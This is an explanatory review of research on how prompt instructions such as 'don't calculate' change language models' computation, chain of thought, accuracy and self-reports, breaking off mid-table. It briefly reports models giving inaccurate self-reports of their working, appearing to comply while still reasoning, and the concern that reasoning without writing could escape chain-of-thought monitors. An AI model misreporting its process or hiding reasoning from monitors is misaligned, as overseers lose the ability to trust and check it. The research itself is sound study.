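# How far instructions in a prompt change what language models compute and report

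## What could an instruction to a language model change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people steer them mainly with instructions in ordinary language, such as "answer in French", "keep it to two sentences", "don't work it out" or "forget what I said about the deadline". Some instructions concern the reply itself, and anyone can check whether the reply complies. Others concern what happens before the reply appears, or inside the program while it produces the reply. The reply is much weaker evidence of whether the model followed these. For example, a model may write "I answered without calculating" when it did calculate.

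### How a model reads and writes

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, groups of digits or symbols. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token based on those scores, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass on the longer text.

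A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, which a user never sees. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how they develop in the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, this vector holds little beyond the identity of the token. The layers in between do the computation, and at the last layer the vector is multiplied by a fixed matrix to give the scores for the next token.

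In each layer, attention lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions but not later ones. Since the number of layers is fixed, a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. For example, if it writes "40 + 30 = 70" while adding 47 and 38, later forward passes can read the 70 from the text instead of computing it again. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states formally that the visible context at every step consists of the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far.

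A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes out before its final answer. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before every reply. Products built on these models usually separate this text from the reply and call it a reasoning trace. They may show the user all of it, a summary or none of it.

### An instruction is more text in the same input

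When a user types "answer without calculating", those words become tokens in the same sequence as the arithmetic problem. The network has no separate input for instructions. A system prompt, which a developer places before the user's message, also becomes part of this sequence. Special markers separate it from the user's words, but the markers are tokens too. (A product may also have settings, such as a limit on reply length, but those belong to the surrounding software.) An instruction can therefore affect the output only by changing the network's activations. Every instruction does this in a trivial sense, since it gives the network more tokens to process. The useful question is whether it changes the activations that compute the answer.

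Models act on instructions because developers train them to. Pre-training, the first stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this stage alone, a model may continue a request with similar text, such as a second request. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. Next, people compare or rate the model's replies, and further training makes the better-rated kinds of reply more likely. *Answer is All You Need* (2024) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, as a first trial of this kind of model. Automatic raters now supply many of the scores. This training doesn't add a separate mechanism for obeying instructions. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) says that after instruction fine-tuning, "deriving an output from an input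 remains a language modeling problem".

Ratings of this kind depend only on the text a model writes. If a model writes "85" with no steps, a rater can't tell whether the network added the numbers, so a reply that only appears to follow the instruction gets the same score as one that does. Training on these ratings therefore rewards a model for leaving the steps out of its reply, but puts much less pressure on what the network computes.

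### Four things that can come apart

Adding "Answer without calculating" to the question "What is 47 + 38?" could change a model's answer, its chain of thought, its activations or its self-report, which is what the model says about its own working. Suppose the model immediately replies "85" and, when asked, says it simply knew the sum. The instruction has removed the chain of thought but left the answer unchanged. The network may still have added the two numbers within a forward pass, in which case the instruction did not prevent the calculation and the self-report is wrong. A reasoning model could also write out the whole addition in its trace and reply only "85", and a user who saw only the reply would think the model had fully complied.

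An instruction can also change a model's activations without visibly changing its output. The 2026 paper on the global workspace includes a prompt that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model replied with an ordinary count to five, but its activations, read with a technique named the Jacobian lens, pointed towards words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

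Each of the four needs its own measurement. For the answer, researchers give a model the same problems with and without the instruction and compare accuracy. If accuracy differs, the wording may have disturbed the computation, or the model may have left out written steps that would have helped it, which does lower accuracy on harder sums. To separate these explanations, researchers use an answer-only condition, which papers call "no-CoT", where the model must answer without writing any steps first. They can enforce it with a prefill, which is text such as "Answer:" that they place at the start of the model's reply for it to continue. They can also insert filler tokens, such as a count to 300, between the question and the answer. These tokens have no bearing on the problem, so any benefit has to come from the additional positions at which the network computes.

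The usual measure for written text is the compliance rate, the share of outputs or reasoning traces that obey the instruction. A program can check mechanical rules, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFEval, a widely used test, has 541 prompts with 25 types of such constraints. Li and colleagues found that also telling the model to reason step by step lowered compliance on IFEval in 13 of 14 models. The rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Models that wrote out their reasoning tended to plan the content and miss the simple rule, or to add a helpful remark that broke it. They also paid less attention to the words stating the constraint while writing the answer. So the text that an instruction causes a model to write can have effects that the instruction's wording alone would not. An experiment that compares only the first prompt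 with the final answer will mix the effects of that text with those of the wording.

To study activations, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from them, such as whether the prompt asks for French. A probe detects only what its designer chose to look for. *PRISM* (2026) sets a more open task, in which a second model reads the activations and lists in plain language the instructions they represent. The scoring measures the share of real instructions that the second model recovers and the share of its listed instructions that it made up. Researchers can also compare activations across prompts to find a concept vector, a direction in the activations that stands for a concept.

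A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. To establish that it does, experimenters need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations directly and observe whether the output changes as predicted. Interventions also allow researchers to check a model's self-reports. If they show how a network reached 85, researchers can compare that process with the model's description of its method. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what produced the answer.

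### Can activations predict whether a model will comply?

Two papers from October 2024 applied these tools to instructions, using open models that are small and old by present standards. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, asked whether the activations of four models already contain a sign of success or failure. They trained linear probes to distinguish responses that complied from those that did not. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen compliant case above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

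The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on unfamiliar types, which is close to guessing. The models' activations thus contained information about whether a reply would follow a familiar type of instruction, such as a formatting rule, but the probes did not detect a general signal of obedience that applied across types.

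Heo and colleagues then moved the activations along the direction that the probe had found. This raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than random changes to the activations did, so the direction has a modest causal role. It tracked the phrasing of the prompt more than the difficulty of the task or of the instruction. The word "know" in the paper's title therefore seems too strong. The signal may depend more on whether the request is phrased in a form that the model handles well than on any knowledge the model has of its own performance.

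Behavioural tests give similar results. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), the best open model scored 92.1% on the original IFEval prompts and 71.0% on a stricter measure that used ten variants of each prompt. The weakest fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), a follow-up to the group's 2024 work, found that internal states improve estimates of whether a model has complied, but remain inadequate in more complex cases.

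### Adding an instruction without writing it

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, went at the problem from the other end. If an instruction leaves a characteristic mark in the activations, then adding the mark by hand should make a model obey an instruction that nobody has written. They took pairs of prompts, one with a plain request ("List some facts about Lionel Messi") and one with the same request plus an instruction (that the output be valid JSON, a data format). For each pair they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and averaged the differences:

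v = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation vector for request i alone, xᵢ⁺ is the vector for the same request with the instruction, and N is the number of pairs. Averaging over many requests cancels what is specific to each one and leaves what the instruction contributes. They scaled v to length one to get a direction u, then added a multiple c of u at a single layer, at every token position, while the model generated text. For format instructions they set c = z̄ − x′·u, where x′ is the current activation vector and z̄ is the average component along u in prompts that contain the instruction. This raised the activations' component along u to the level that the written instruction would normally produce.

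The four models tested were Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. With no instruction in the text, their replies met the format rules about 10% of the time by accident, as when a reply happened to contain no commas. Adding the direction raised compliance to about 30%, which is good evidence that the direction carries the instruction causally. The written instruction alone raised compliance much further, to between 60% and 90% depending on the model, and adding the direction to it gave a notable further gain in only two of the four models. The method did not work well for some instructions. One required the reply to end with a particular sentence that differed from prompt to prompt, and averaging over prompts loses that sentence.

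Length could be adjusted more gradually. Stolfo and colleagues derived a direction for brevity from instructions such as "The answer should be brief" and applied it at different strengths while Phi-3 answered a request for a film plot. The model wrote 324 words at strength 0, 203 at 10, 81 at 20, and a single sentence of 23 words at 40.

The oddest result was that the direction for "do not use the word w" made w more likely. When the team checked which tokens the direction favoured, w ranked high. Even if the model had also registered the negation, the strongest component of the difference was the word itself. The team made w less likely by computing the direction for *including* the word and subtracting it.

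In a few cases, this kind of steering made the models repeat themselves or write nonsense, and later work treats such oversteering as a continuing problem. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) therefore proposes adjusting the steering strength at each step of generation. *SAIF* (2025) looks for finer structure than one averaged direction. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into separate features, some of which are specific to instructions.

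### Where the instruction goes

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, traced an instruction's path through the network, which neither 2024 paper did. They gave very small puzzles to three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A prompt might list mango and iron, then ask for the fruit. While the model processed it, they replaced the activations at the word "fruit" with those from a run that had asked for the metal. This swap usually flipped the answer to iron when made in the early layers, but almost never did from a certain layer on. Swapping activations at words that were identical in both prompts changed nothing, so the flips came from the instruction. In two-step puzzles, the swap stopped working at about the same depth.

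Pola and Balasubramanian interpret this layer as the point where the network switches from reading the prompt to doing the task. The swap itself supports a narrower claim, that by this layer the network has already extracted the information it uses from that word. Their interpretation also fits the finding that replacing the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, began to have an effect only after that layer, though the effect was weaker.

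Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, examined a model's activations at the full stop or colon that ends an instruction. Attention runs only backwards, so these activations cannot depend on a query that comes later. To test whether they hold enough information about the task to be useful, the team copied them into a prompt that contained the query but no instruction. The right answer moved up in the model's ranking. The effect of copying from two layers at once was larger than the sum of the effects of copying from each alone. This may be one reason why adding a direction at a single layer, as in the steering experiments of 2024, reproduces only part of the written instruction's effect.

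The models were versions of OLMo-2 released at successive stages of training. A linear probe distinguished the instructions for different tasks with over 98% accuracy, across 200 rewordings of each in the purpose-built tasks, even in the version with only pre-training. Models thus seem to distinguish instructions before any training to obey them. According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, the later stages add a link from the instruction to the right computation. They describe the instruction's representation as a "circuit selector". In the early layers, mostly the same attention heads (the components that move information between positions) were active for every task, but in the later layers the active heads depended on the task.

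This finding comes closest, of those covered here, to showing that an instruction can change how a network works. It is based on models with 1 billion parameters and short instructions that were clearly separate from the query. Those instructions also called for different outputs, such as the comparative of an adjective or its opposite. "Answer without calculating" is a more unusual instruction because it calls for the same output by a different method, and an instruction can only select a method the model already has.

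The content of an instruction affects how much of the network it changes. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 100 queries under 20 system prompts through 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each layer's activations with and without the prompt, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two sets have the same geometry, and counted a layer as restructured when the score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts restructured 50.3% of layers on average and format prompts 44.5%, compared with 4.9% for near-empty prompts. Among the personas, a Shakespearean actor restructured more layers (61.2%) than a kindergarten teacher (36.2%), which suggests that prompts change more of the network when they call for a style further from the model's usual one. Results also differed widely between model families. Across all prompts, the share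 of restructured layers was 20.1% in the largest Qwen-2.5 model and 64.2% in a Llama model of nearly the same size.

A probe could identify the category of the prompt at every layer of those 14 models, with a mean accuracy of 97.8% where chance was 21%. Usama and Chang conclude that a network can register an instruction throughout while reorganising itself in only some places. However, all 1,900 samples came from 19 prompts, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those particular texts. In their causal test, restoring the no-prompt activations in the five most affected layers changed the output more than restoring them in the five least affected, in 16 of 17 models. This result is only suggestive, because the test used ten coding queries per model and a rough count of lines that look like code. The similarity scores also come from a single forward pass over the prompt and query,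 so they don't show how these differences develop once the model starts to write.

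## Does telling a model not to calculate make its arithmetic worse?

Arithmetic suits this question because a program can mark thousands of answers as right or wrong. When researchers tell a model to leave out its working, it usually does worse on multi-step problems and about as well on single-step ones. However, nearly all of these experiments use instructions about what the model writes in its reply, and researchers have rarely told a model not to calculate.

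### Four requests that sound alike

Someone who wants a quick answer to 47 × 38 might type "don't show your working", "give me only the answer", "just guess, don't calculate" or "work it out in your head". People use these phrases almost interchangeably, but a model would have to do different things to obey them.

"Don't show your working" restricts only the reply, so a reasoning model can write out multiplication in its trace and still comply. "Give me only the answer" also rules out any surrounding sentence in the reply, but it doesn't restrict the trace either. A model without a trace can write steps only in its reply, so either instruction removes the written steps altogether.

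"Just guess" asks for a different method. A person asked to guess 47 × 38 might round it to 50 × 40 and say "about 2,000". A model that replied "1786" would be correct but would probably have disobeyed, since a guess is rarely exact, although it might have memorised the product. High accuracy would therefore be a sign that the model was not following the instruction. "Work it out in your head" asks for the calculation without writing it out, which a model that produces no reasoning text can do only inside its forward passes.

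Real instructions often don't distinguish between these requests. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT model to explain the sentence "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The model explained it as a request to leave the steps out of the reply, although the sentence literally forbids any reasoning. One of its examples was 27 × 14, where a worked reply would be 27 × (10 + 4) = 270 + 108 = 378 and a direct reply would be just 378. The researchers used the sentence in the same sense and made no claims about computation inside the network. A model's explanation of an instruction is weak evidence of how it processes that instruction, but one would expect this reading from training in which raters see only the text.

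### Why a bare answer is harder to produce

On paper, most people would split 47 × 38 into two partial products and add them:

47 × 30 = 1410

47 × 8 = 376

1410 + 376 = 1786

A model that writes these lines only has to add two numbers already in the text when it reaches the last one. In the answer-only condition, the model has to write the first digits of 1786 straight after the question, before it has written either partial product.

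Writing the digits from left to right makes the problem harder. Suppose the model writes one digit per token. The 1 is easy, because the product must lie between 40 × 30 = 1200 and 50 × 40 = 2000. The 7 is harder, because it depends on the hundreds digits of both partial products, 4 and 3, and on whether the remaining digits, 10 and 76, add up to 100 or more, which would carry a 1. The final 6 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so it is the easiest digit after the 1, and someone working on paper would start there, but the model writes it last. Many models also use tokens of up to three digits, so the first prediction may have to be "178". A model can't change a token after writing it, and an answer-only reply leaves no room for a correction.

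Models can do easy sums without writing out the steps. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, got 98.3% of three-digit additions right when instructed to write only the completed sum and no explanation. But in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), models solved longer chains of small sums with nearly 100% accuracy when they wrote out the intermediate results, and their accuracy was low when they didn't.

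### From asking for steps to getting them unasked

In the best-known early result, researchers found in 2022 that adding an instruction to write more, "Let's think step by step", to a question greatly improved the answers of GPT-3, an OpenAI model. *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for six sets of arithmetic problems. On MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems that later studies also use, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, it fell slightly, from 72.2% to 69.6%.

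The lower figures come from a prompt that ended with words such as "the answer (arabic numerals) is". A number naturally comes next, so the model writes one, even though the phrase does not forbid reasoning.

Chen and colleagues then tested ChatGPT in three ways. In the first, the question ended with the same answer phrase. In the second, ChatGPT responded freely to the bare question, then was given its own response with the answer phrase attached. The third added "Let's think step by step" to the question. On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored 44.0% when it had to answer at once, 75.8% with the bare question and 74.4% with the step-by-step instruction.

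The instruction had become redundant because ChatGPT wrote steps without it. Asked how many punches Joe throws in five three-minute rounds at 25 punches a minute, it wrote out 25 × 3 = 75 and 75 × 5 = 375 before giving the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the model on similar problems together with the step-by-step instruction, so it now followed the instruction even when the prompt left it out. They could not inspect the training data, but the difference between tasks fits their explanation. On puzzles in which people swap objects, ChatGPT did not write steps without being asked, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 27.7% to 58.9%.

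*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) found similar behavior with plain expressions. When the only instruction was "Calculate:", ChatGPT wrote out steps for long expressions and answered easy ones directly. It scored 74% overall with this prompt, compared with 66% when the prompt told it to solve the equation step by step.

Chat models, then, had come to write out their steps by default. An experimenter who wanted only the answer now had to suppress the steps, and the interesting instruction became the one to write less.

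### Calculation that the question doesn't need

Leaving out steps can also help. In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built a set of 2,978 questions that need no arithmetic. They took problems from GSM8K and replaced the final question with one whose answer was already in the text. One problem describes an author who finishes a book every two months and has been writing for 20 years, then asks how many years he has been writing. A version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, multiplied and divided the numbers and answered 10.

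Chiang and Lee counted a reply as redundant if it contained an operator such as ×, + or =. This was true of 11.7% of GPT-4's replies, 47.1% of ChatGPT's, and more than 80% for all three Llama 2 models. Replies with calculations were also wrong more often. ChatGPT was right in 96.6% of its replies without calculations and in 60.7% of those with them. This comparison can't show that the calculation caused the errors, because a confusing question might lead to both. Some of the questions were faulty, and after checking 250 by hand, Chiang and Lee estimated that about 85% were valid.

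A second test gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Chiang and Lee told the models that, if the question was simple enough, "you can omit the step-by-step reasoning and just give the answer". Redundant calculation fell in all five models, and accuracy rose. For the largest Llama 2 model, redundancy fell from 80.3% to 54.4% and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 73.3%. For Claude 2, redundancy fell from 74.7% to 40.7% but accuracy barely changed, from 88.4% to 88.5%. The instruction permitted bare answers but didn't require them, so the models could still calculate on questions they didn't treat as simple.

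Training probably explains part of the habit. Chiang and Lee gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT pairs of replies and asked which was better, using the two models as stand-ins for the automatic raters that score replies during training. When the long reply was wrong and the short one right, GPT-4 chose the long one in 34% of cases, and ChatGPT chose it consistently. Training on such ratings would reward a model for padding its arithmetic.

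### An instruction against reasoning, on short puzzles

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, ran one of the earliest direct tests of an instruction to leave out reasoning. They wrote 150 puzzles modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The answer is 59 days, but many people say 30.

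ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 normally wrote out their reasoning on these puzzles. The researchers stopped this by adding a request to "Provide the shortest possible answer", two sample answers and the words "do not explain your reasoning". Written reasoning fell from 97% of replies to none in ChatGPT-3.5, and from 84% to none in ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, but ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of its replies that fell into the trap rose from 0% to 10%.

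That is a small loss for removing all the written work. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the two models have "well-developed intuition" for such puzzles. A simpler explanation is that the puzzles need very little calculation. They come in three types, each with its own short rule. For the bats, the rule is to subtract one day from the total. A model can pick up these rules easily. In the team's follow-up, an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 12% of the doubling puzzles without help and 92% after seeing seven solved examples in the prompt, still with no written steps. The experiment therefore shows that a ban on explanations does little harm when a puzzle takes one operation, but it did not test problems that take five.

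The instruction "Do not explain your reasoning" also only tells a model to leave its reasoning out of the reply, so a model can reason and still follow it.

### What happens when newer models obey

Lei and colleagues tested six more recent models on longer problems from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered with its thinking mode off, or at its lowest setting, and with no instruction about reasoning. They then added "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." They counted a reply as compliant only if it contained an answer in the required format and nothing else of substance.

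A model can still work through a problem in its reply when its thinking mode is switched off. On GSM8K and MATH, all three Qwen models (open models from the Chinese company Alibaba) wrote something besides the answer every time, because they worked the problem out in the reply. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) shows the same thing in a small reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Skipping its thinking stage cut its average output on GSM8K from 2,455 tokens to 261, which still leaves plenty of room for working, and lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 72.7%.

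The table shows what Lei and colleagues found when they added the instruction. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: compliance | MATH: change in accuracy | MATH: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | 0.0% | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | −49.0 | 93.2% | −6.2 | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.9 | 0.5% | −1.8 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −25.1 | 86.8% | −16.9 | 60.9% |
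| GPT-5.4 | −22.7 | 100% | −28.5 | 99.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +11.0 | 0.0% | +12.6 | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell sharply only in models that followed the instruction not to calculate. On GSM8K, the smallest and largest Qwen models almost never complied, and their accuracy hardly changed. The mid-sized Qwen model complied in 93.2% of its replies, and its accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 44.4%. Gemini-3-Flash's results are hard to interpret. Its lowest thinking setting reduces thinking without turning it off, none of its replies counted as compliant on any type of question, and its accuracy went up.

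Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in more than how much they comply. GPT-5.4 complied fully on GSM8K yet lost less than half as much accuracy as Qwen3-32B, which suggests that some models can do more of the calculation without writing it out. Still, the pattern explains why averages are misleading here. Across the five models whose thinking could be switched off completely, mean accuracy on the two sets fell by about 15 points, and mean compliance was only about 40%. That average drop includes models that ignored the instruction and so lost no accuracy from it.

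Lei and colleagues also tried a milder instruction: "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." On MATH, Qwen3-32B scored only 36.9% with this wording, compared with 66.1% with the strict one. The strict wording lowered accuracy less because the model mostly ignored it, with nearly three-quarters of its replies failing the compliance test. Under the milder wording, the model wrote a few words before the answer, but these were much less related to the problem.

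How much accuracy falls also depends on the subject. Lei and colleagues tested the strict instruction on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 89.4% in elementary mathematics and from 86.0% to 66.0% in college mathematics, though that part has only 100 questions. It stayed at 93.6% in marketing and 86.5% in world religions. Even without the instruction, the model gave bare answers to nearly all the marketing and religion questions, so there were few steps to remove.

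Even within mathematics, the size of the effect depends on the form of the question. The researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms, a yes-or-no check of a proposed answer and an open question. The strict instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 24.9 points on the multiple-choice version, 12.2 on the open version and 9.3 on the yes-or-no version. The open version was already much harder, so accuracy there had less room to fall. Checking an answer can be easier than calculating one because a model may be able to reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. For example, 47 × 38 can't be 1788, because 7 × 8 = 56 and so the product must end in 6. A yes-or-no answer is also much easier to guess.

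### Forcing the answer to come first

Models often don't follow the instruction, so researchers who want a true answer-only condition add something stronger, such as a prefill. They can also put solved examples in the prompt, each with only the answer immediately after the question, so that the model copies the format.

Lei and colleagues tried a prefill on the three Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting each reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box for the model to fill in. They graded whatever the model put in that box, even if it corrected itself later. Average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on the open mathematics problems and from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions.

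The 51-point drop slightly overstates how much missing steps lower accuracy, because replies with an empty or unfinished box counted as wrong. But only 5.7% of replies to the open problems had an unusable box, far too few to account for the drop. The prefill runs also used smaller samples for some models and a different version of DeepSeek.

The models had a strong tendency to work problems out despite the instruction. Qwen3-4B filled the box first, but then reasoned about the problem anyway in 98.9% of its replies to the open problems. Its first answers were right only 18.6% of the time. Other replies got around the constraint. On one GSM8K problem, Qwen3-235B wrote "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" inside the box, so its working still came before its answer.

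The same opening words had almost no effect when placed at the end of the user's message instead of at the start of the reply. Qwen3-32B again worked through every GSM8K problem step by step and scored 93.6%. The model could disregard the words when they were part of the user's message, but at the start of the reply they took up the space where it would have written the steps.

### How much can a model do without writing anything?

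Accuracy on a fixed set of problems depends on how hard the problems are, which makes it difficult to compare models over several years. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff instead used how long tasks take humans as the scale. They extended earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, who was part of their larger team. The team ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and the use of software tools.

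They kept written reasoning out with prompts designed for each benchmark and with structured-output constraints, which restrict the form of what a model can write. For each question they also needed the average time a person would take with a calculator, pen and paper but no language model. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are constants fitted for that model. The chance is one half when ln t = a/b, so the model's 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). A horizon of three minutes means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people three minutes, however long the model itself takes.

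Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all 14 models, this horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Kwa and colleagues had earlier reported a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and that most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

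To check the result without relying on human times, the team also measured difficulty by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed for each question. They used its shortest successful attempt out of eight. On this scale, GPT-5.5 could answer questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days (95% interval 341 to 571). The agreement between the scales makes the yearly doubling more credible. The team dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, but reports that models rarely solved these without written reasoning.

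The three-minute figure is rough because Ward and colleagues had measured human times for only some benchmarks. They ran small trials for others and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. Questions that test factual recall may also inflate the figure, since a model can remember answers that a person would have to work out or look up. But a reasoning model may do badly simply because short answers are unlike what it learned to produce, so Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

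The horizon also does not measure mental arithmetic. A person with a calculator can work out 47 × 38 in seconds, so it counts as a very short task, even though a model has to do it within a few forward passes. A problem that takes someone with a calculator three minutes is more likely to involve choosing a method and combining several results.

Developers monitor some models by reading their chains of thought, and a model that can do more without writing could keep more of its reasoning from such a monitor. Ward and colleagues measured how much models could do without writing because of this safety concern, but they do not claim that current models hide anything.

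### The missing experiment

In most of these experiments, the missing steps could explain the whole fall in accuracy. To isolate the effect of the words "don't calculate", an experimenter would have to keep the format of the reply fixed. They could give a model the same multiplication problems with "give only the answer", "guess, don't calculate" or "calculate carefully, but write only the answer", using the same prefill each time and limiting the reply to a single number. Any difference in accuracy would then have to come from the wording. No published experiment of exactly this kind has been found, though one could easily have been missed in a longer list of test prompts.

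Lei and colleagues came close to testing this when they told Qwen3-32B to answer "without any reasoning". On two sets of yes-or-no questions and 895 multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, the model gave only the answer every time, even before they added the instruction, so the instruction could not change the format of its replies. Accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.7% on one yes-or-no set, from 71.3% to 72.1% on the other, and from 58.8% to 58.2% on the moral scenarios. The instruction therefore had almost no effect on accuracy when there were no written steps to remove. But these questions call for reading, recall and judgement, and the model may have taken the instruction to be about its reply. "Guess" and "don't calculate" are harder to interpret that way.

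*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) offers a weaker hint. It compares a prompt that requests an answer without a reasoning trace with a procedure that asks for the answer after zero steps of thinking. The two methods had similar average accuracy, which would be expected if leaving out the steps mattered more than the request to omit them. The paper notes that similar averages do not show that the methods succeed on the same questions.

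Even the ideal experiment would need careful interpretation. Suppose a model told to guess 47 × 38 replies "2000". It may have rounded both numbers and multiplied them. It may also have computed 1786, or most of it, and then written a rounder number because guesses are usually round. The answer is wrong in both cases, so researchers could only tell which had happened by examining the activations.

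## Is it the wording of the instruction or the written steps that matter?

Accuracy falls when a model leaves out its written steps, but the wording of the instruction could also have a separate effect. Researchers can test this by replacing the steps with meaningless text and describing that text to the model in different ways. If the description matters, accuracy should change with it even though the text stays the same.

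### The same filler under different descriptions

The cleanest test of this kind is a follow-up to a larger experiment. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, 907 fairly easy competition math problems. He made it answer at once by using ten solved examples, a prefill of "Answer:" and an instruction ending "no reasoning, just the number". In some runs he also put filler tokens (a count from 1 to 300) between the problem and the answer, and told the model that they were "extra space to process the problem". With the filler, accuracy rose from 45% to 51%.

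A reader of the post suggested instead that the description might have led the model to treat the problem as one where people expect a correct answer, and that the filler might have done nothing. Greenblatt then varied the description and the filler separately.

| Description in the prompt | No filler | Count from 1 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| "Extra space to process the problem" | 45.8% | 51.1% |
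| "Distractor tokens" | not run | 51.1% |

The filler raised accuracy by 5.2 points without a description and by 5.3 points when Greenblatt described it as extra space. The description raised accuracy by only 0.7 points with filler, or about six problems out of 907. Without filler, Greenblatt told the model to expect a count to 300 but didn't include one, and the description raised accuracy by 0.6 points. The gain therefore came from the filler tokens and not from the description.

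The reader had proposed a harsher wording, which said the distractor tokens would give the model space "to forget the problem". Greenblatt reported no runs with that wording. He labelled the tokens as distractors but didn't give that purpose, and an instruction to forget could do harm that the label doesn't. The solved examples may also have made any description redundant, since they already showed the model what kind of answer to give. All the runs kept the instruction not to reason, so its effect can't be determined from them.

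### Which models benefit?

Greenblatt got similar gains by repeating the problem. He tried this on the competition problems and on generated arithmetic, nested expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. On the arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy of the expression, 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten, and increasing the number of copies from ten to forty made no difference.

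He then compared 17 models on the arithmetic. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, then a count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
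| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

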